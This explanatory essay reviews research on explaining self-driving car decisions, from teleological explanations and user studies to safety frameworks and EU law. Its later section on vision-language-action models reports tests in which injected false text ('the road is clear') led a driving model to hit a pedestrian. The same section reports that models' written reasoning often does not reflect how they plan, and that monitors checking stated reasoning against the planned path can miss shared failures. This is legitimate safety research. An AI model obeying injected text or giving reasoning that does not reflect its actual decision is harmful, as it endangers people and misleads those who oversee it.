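Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people like teleological explanations equally whether the driver is a person or a machine, but their experiment tested a narrower claim. The label for the vehicle varied only for participants who wrote explanations, and those who read "car" were never told that a human was driving. The questions that raters answered about quality and trust always referred to a "self-driving car".

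In the experiment, the label made no detectable difference to how much purpose the writers' explanations contained or how good the raters found them. The evidence for this is strong, with Bayes factors of 0.02, so the data are about fifty times more likely if the label has no effect than if it has one. To learn whether people want purposes from a machine as much as from a person, researchers would have to tell half of the raters that a human was driving.

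People can also talk about a car's goals without believing that it has a mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires, to predict what it will do, the "intentional stance". People do this when they complain that a laptop "won't talk to the printer". An engineer can check a claim about the car's goals against IGP2's reward, but a neural network trained to imitate human drivers might have nothing comparable to check against.

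Gyevnár and colleagues warn that purpose-based explanations can be misused. After a crash, a company could describe the car's actions as if a person had chosen them, drawing attention away from the car's designers. Even when well meant, a sentence such as "The car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" encourages anthropomorphism (seeing the machine as a person), which may bias people in ways that are hard to predict.

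Much of this risk seems to come from the verb "wanted". "The car stopped to avoid the pedestrian" gives the same purpose without mentioning a desire, and CEMA's "It will decrease the time to goal" has no mental vocabulary. The raters scored goals, desires and intentions on a single scale, so we can't tell from the survey whether people would like explanations that give a purpose less if they had no mental verbs.

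### Satisfaction and understanding

Both of Gyevnár's surveys measured what people thought of the explanations, which can differ from what they learned from them. In Celar and Byrne's first experiment, people found counterfactual explanations more helpful than causal ones but were no better at predicting an app's decisions. In a second experiment, people decided whether they themselves would drive, and counterfactual explanations did improve their accuracy.

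In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should test what people can do with an explanation, for example by asking them to predict an agent's next action, pick its goal from a list, or find a change to the scene that would alter its decision. They would use opinion ratings only as a complement, because an explanation that leaves people confident but wrong could be worse than none. They also recommend including a group that gets no explanation. Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with questions about goals and actions, but a language model answered them.

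An explanation must not give away the answer to the test. If it states the car's goal, asking people to pick the goal from a list is pointless. Teleological explanations do state the goal, so they need another test, such as asking people to predict what the car would do in a new situation.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tried the goal test on 100 people in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained agents to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man with one of four goals, from eating dots to losing a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw a moment from a game with an explanation and had to pick the agent's goal, which random guessing would get right 25% of the time. They also rated how well each type of explanation helped them understand the goal.

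| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Map of the parts of the screen that most influenced the action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the sentence almost as well as the video, but they did barely better than chance with it. They rated the reward forecast lowest but got their second-best results with it. The study used a video game, which is very different from traffic, and a sentence about the next action contains less information than CEMA's explanations do. Still, the results show that people can find a sentence clear without learning much from it.

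Winikoff compared giving people explanations with giving them none, and found no clear benefit from explaining. In some situations, a full explanation was worse than none. CEMA has not yet been tested this way. Researchers could show people part of a drive, give them CEMA's explanation, one from a person, or none, and ask them what the car will do when the next driver cuts in.

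## How explanations can serve the safety of the vehicle

Engineers need explanations to find faults in a self-driving car, and regulators need them to judge whether it is fit for the road. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) reviews the methods that researchers had proposed for these purposes. Gyevnár and Anton Kuznietsov, an automotive engineer at the Technical University of Darmstadt, contributed equally to the review, which they wrote with Cheng Wang, Steven Peters and Stefano Albrecht.

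In September 2023, the team searched three databases (Scopus, Web of Science and IEEE Xplore) for papers that combined words for explanation and self-driving with words for safety or trust. They narrowed the results to the car's main tasks: perception, prediction and planning, and control of the steering and speed. After removing duplicates, they had 256 papers. A separate search for frameworks, which are designs for fitting XAI into a whole car, found 17.

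The team then filtered the papers twice, reading the full text the second time. They kept those that proposed something concrete and were motivated by safety or trust, and dropped those that were mainly about other applications or did not try to explain anything. This left 84 publications. The review's tables list a user study for only seven methods, including CEMA.

### What safe driving requires of AI

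The team found no published requirements specifically for AI in driving. They combined the European Commission's ethics guidelines with a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and sorted the requirements by whether they concern data, the model or human agency.

The data requirements are about privacy and fairness. A car's cameras record faces and number plates, and one study cited in the review found that pedestrian detectors were more likely to miss children and people with darker skin. The model has to cope with bad weather, worn parts and hostile road users. Developers must be able to debug it, and investigators must be able to determine who is liable after a crash.

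The occupants' agency depends on the level of automation. In a level 3 car, the driver can do other things but must be ready to take over. At levels 4 and 5, nobody has to be ready to take over, and passengers can hardly contest a decision that may injure them. The team suggests that explanations could at least help calibrate passengers' trust.

Kuznietsov and colleagues conclude that XAI is essential for meeting these requirements, which is a stronger claim than their argument supports. An explanation may show why a detector misses children, but counting the misses is enough to show that the problem exists. They do accept that testing, documentation and estimates of uncertainty are also necessary.

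### Five uses of explanation

Interpretable design means building a system so that people can follow how it gets from input to output. Examples include IGP2 and a traffic-sign recognition system by Chaghazardi and colleagues, which extracts features such as colour and shape and learns logical rules for combining them. If the recognition system makes a mistake, an engineer can inspect the rule behind it. Small changes to a sign can fool a neural network, but the rule-based system resisted such attacks better than other leading methods.

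Engineers can build an interpretable surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates a black box. Ponn and colleagues trained one to predict how well a camera-based object detector performs from facts about the surroundings. Engineers can use it to find the conditions in which the detector tends to miss objects.

The review also classes CEMA as a surrogate, since CEMA uses a simple model to describe what a planner does. CEMA could reveal, for example, that a planner brakes for an irrelevant parked car. But CEMA fits this category only loosely. It was tested on IGP2, which is not a black box, and the review's table gives its scope as "global", meaning the whole planner, although each of its regressions covers a single decision. The review lists XAVI, which explains the same planner, under interpretable design.

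Interpretable monitoring checks a system's output while the car is driving. Hacker and Seewig's monitor for traffic signs covers one part of the image at a time and records how much each part affects the network's output. It then compares the resulting map with a stored one for the same type of sign. A large difference suggests that the network is reacting to something other than the sign, such as a tree behind it.

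Auxiliary explanations are by-products of the system's own computation, often heat maps that highlight the influential parts of an image. Nowak and colleagues made heat maps for a network that detects bus chargers. The maps helped them find spurious detections and improve the training data.

Interpretable validation takes place before the car reaches the road. An algorithm generates behaviour by other road users that is difficult for the car to handle, in a form that people can read. Corso and Kochenderfer did this with temporal logic, which can express conditions such as "the pedestrian steps out less than two seconds before the car arrives". An engineer then learns what kind of situation makes the car fail. Only five works in the review took this approach.

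### What SHAP scores can hide

Several surrogates use SHAP, a method that scores how much each input contributed to an output. In principle, it adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much each one changes the output, and averages over every possible order:

score of input i = average over all orders of [output with i and the inputs before it − output with only the inputs before it]

An invented example shows how this can mislead. Two cars each have a camera and a laser scanner, and all four sensors report a pedestrian. Car A brakes if either of its sensors reports one, while car B brakes only if both do. In car A, the sensor that comes first in the order gets all the credit, and in car B the sensor that comes last does. Averaged over the two possible orders, every sensor scores 0.5, even though car A would still brake if its camera failed and car B would not.

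Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that SHAP can disagree with other measures of importance, and that an important input is not necessarily a cause. They also say that SHAP is commonly used in planning and prediction, and that only three surrogates there avoided it. But their table lists four that avoided it and two that used it, so SHAP seems to be used less than they suggest.

### SafeX and a missed pedestrian

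The team proposes combining these methods in a framework called SafeX. Its explainable monitoring system sits between the car and its user, checks the output of each module (perception, planning and control) and answers the user's questions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) presented an earlier framework that also included an explanation component but, according to the review, did not specify how different techniques would fit into it.

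Suppose that all three modules are neural networks and the object detector misses a pedestrian on a crossing. In this version of SafeX, a concept bottleneck model monitors the detector. This model bases its output on features that people have names for, so it might find a head and legs where the detector found nothing, and the disagreement would trigger a warning. This works only if the model searches the image itself, rather than just checking the objects that the detector reported.

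The planner's own monitor, a decision tree, might not help. If it receives the same faulty list of objects as the planner, it will approve a plan to drive on. The tree's developers had also tested it only on lane changes.

After a warning, SafeX allows a simpler, interpretable function to take over, so the car could switch to a cautious planner and brake. The passenger might hear that the car is braking because someone may be on the crossing. An engineer could get the detector's heat map and a surrogate model's list of conditions in which the detector often fails. The review doesn't specify the manoeuvre or the messages, so the ones here are only examples.

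This version of SafeX uses CEMA to explain the planner. If the monitor had missed the pedestrian too, CEMA would have simulated a scene without one. It might have explained, correctly, that the car kept its speed to arrive sooner, but that explanation would not have alerted anyone to the danger.

Kuznietsov and colleagues proposed SafeX as a concept but did not build it. There appears to be no published implementation or test of the whole framework since, so it is unknown how often it would brake for no reason or whether its monitors could keep up with the driving software.

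### Plausible explanations as safety evidence

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, meaning it sounds right but does not reflect how the system reached its decision. A heat map centred on a pedestrian looks reassuring even if the network braked because of the stripes on the crossing. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that attention weights, which many auxiliary explanations rely on, can be misleading even when they look right, and that people may then trust the car too much or too little. They acknowledge that such explanations would not satisfy a court or a regulator.

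Their answer is a "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which every layer has holes but other layers cover them. This works only if the layers fail in different situations. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and a monitor misses one in 100. If their failures are independent, both miss one pedestrian in 100,000. If darkness affects both, and the monitor misses half of the pedestrians that the detector misses, both miss one in 2,000. Layers that share a camera or training data are more likely to fail together.

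Faithfulness to the detector's actual reasons matters less for a monitor than for a heat map or a surrogate. Engineers can count how many of the detector's errors a monitor catches without knowing why they happened, but they could look for the wrong fault if a heat map shows the wrong reasons.

### Cars that write out their reasoning

The review hardly covered generative models, although the team thought that they might be able to explain their own decisions. Researchers have since built many vision-language-action models for driving. These take in camera images, write out reasoning, such as "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk", and produce a path for the car. This reasoning may not faithfully explain how the model chose the path.

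In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song and colleagues (2025) compared driving models trained with and without written reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning had little effect on planning, but leaving out information about the car's motion and route had a large effect. They proposed that the reasoning is a by-product of training. However, comparing separately trained models can't show whether a particular model uses the text it writes.

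In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's text influences the path it plans. Using a driving simulator at Uber, they replaced the text and measured how the path changed. With a model called ORION, the text usually agreed with the car's behaviour, but its meaning did not seem to influence the path. One passage reduced the distance that the model planned to cover in three seconds by 0.44 m on average. The same words in random order reduced it by 0.43 m, and the word "depicts" repeated many times reduced it by 0.85 m.

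Alpamayo 1.5, a model from Nvidia, did respond to meaning. On an empty road, text about a car ahead slowed the simulated car, leaving it 20 m behind its usual position after about six seconds. This influence makes the text more informative but also more dangerous. When the team inserted text saying that the road was clear, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, although it always stopped when the model used its own text. The false text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. Alpamayo had learned from real footage, so the unfamiliar simulator images probably exaggerated the influence of the text.

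*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested four driving models on real footage. Changing the decision stated in the text moved Alpamayo 1.5's path at most 19% as much as blanking out its cameras did. ORION and AutoVLA generally reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to text with a different meaning.

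The team also checked whether each car went in the direction its text stated. On one dataset, AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 scenes, even though changing the meaning of the text had little effect on the path. So text and path can agree without one causing the other. Alpamayo 1.5's path matched its text in only 71 of 155 scenes, about as often as expected by chance. This figure may exaggerate the mismatch, because the team judged direction by where the path ended, and a bend in the road could cancel a small nudge to one side.

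In another test, the team erased objects that appeared as reasons in the models' text, much as AXIS removes a vehicle from a simulation. The erased objects no longer appeared in the new text, but the new path did not always match that text.

A model that can answer questions about causes does not necessarily drive well. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 7,285 questions, including whether a car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model got 70.6% right, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered well were no better than the others at adjusting their paths to such imagined changes.

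In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model's text more faithful by rewarding the model for keeping its observations, reasoning and path consistent. On artificially edited scenes, the trained model was 1.6 times as responsive to rare events as a leading model. But the researchers point out that a model could write consistent text and still compute its path in some other way.

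*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) applies a similar check while the car is driving. A monitor compares the stated reasoning with the planned path, which is close to the review's idea of interpretable monitoring. The monitor could detect an error if the reasoning called for a stop but the path continued, but probably not if both the reasoning and the path failed to account for a pedestrian.

CEMA avoids the problem of unfaithful text because it infers causes from simulated behaviour rather than from the text a planner generates. In principle, it could also explain one of these models, given a simulator with realistic enough camera images.

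### Transparency under the EU's AI Act

*Bridging the Transparency Gap* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023) argues that XAI researchers and EU lawmakers understand transparency differently. Researchers treat it as a property of an algorithm and a goal in itself. In the AI Act, it is a means to other ends, such as holding someone accountable for harm. An accurate list of causes might satisfy a researcher without helping an injured pedestrian challenge the manufacturer. The paper also recommends that regulators assess an AI system and its explanation tool as one unit, so that they do not overlook complications the tool introduces.

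The paper discussed the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. The EU published the final Act in 2024 and amended it through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the rules for high-risk AI start to apply on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. But cars are largely outside these rules, because *Annex I* lists the EU's vehicle-approval laws in Section B, and under *Article 2* only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to products in that section. Article 13, which contains the main transparency requirements that Gyevnar and colleagues discuss, is not one of them, so those requirements could apply to self-driving cars only through vehicle law.
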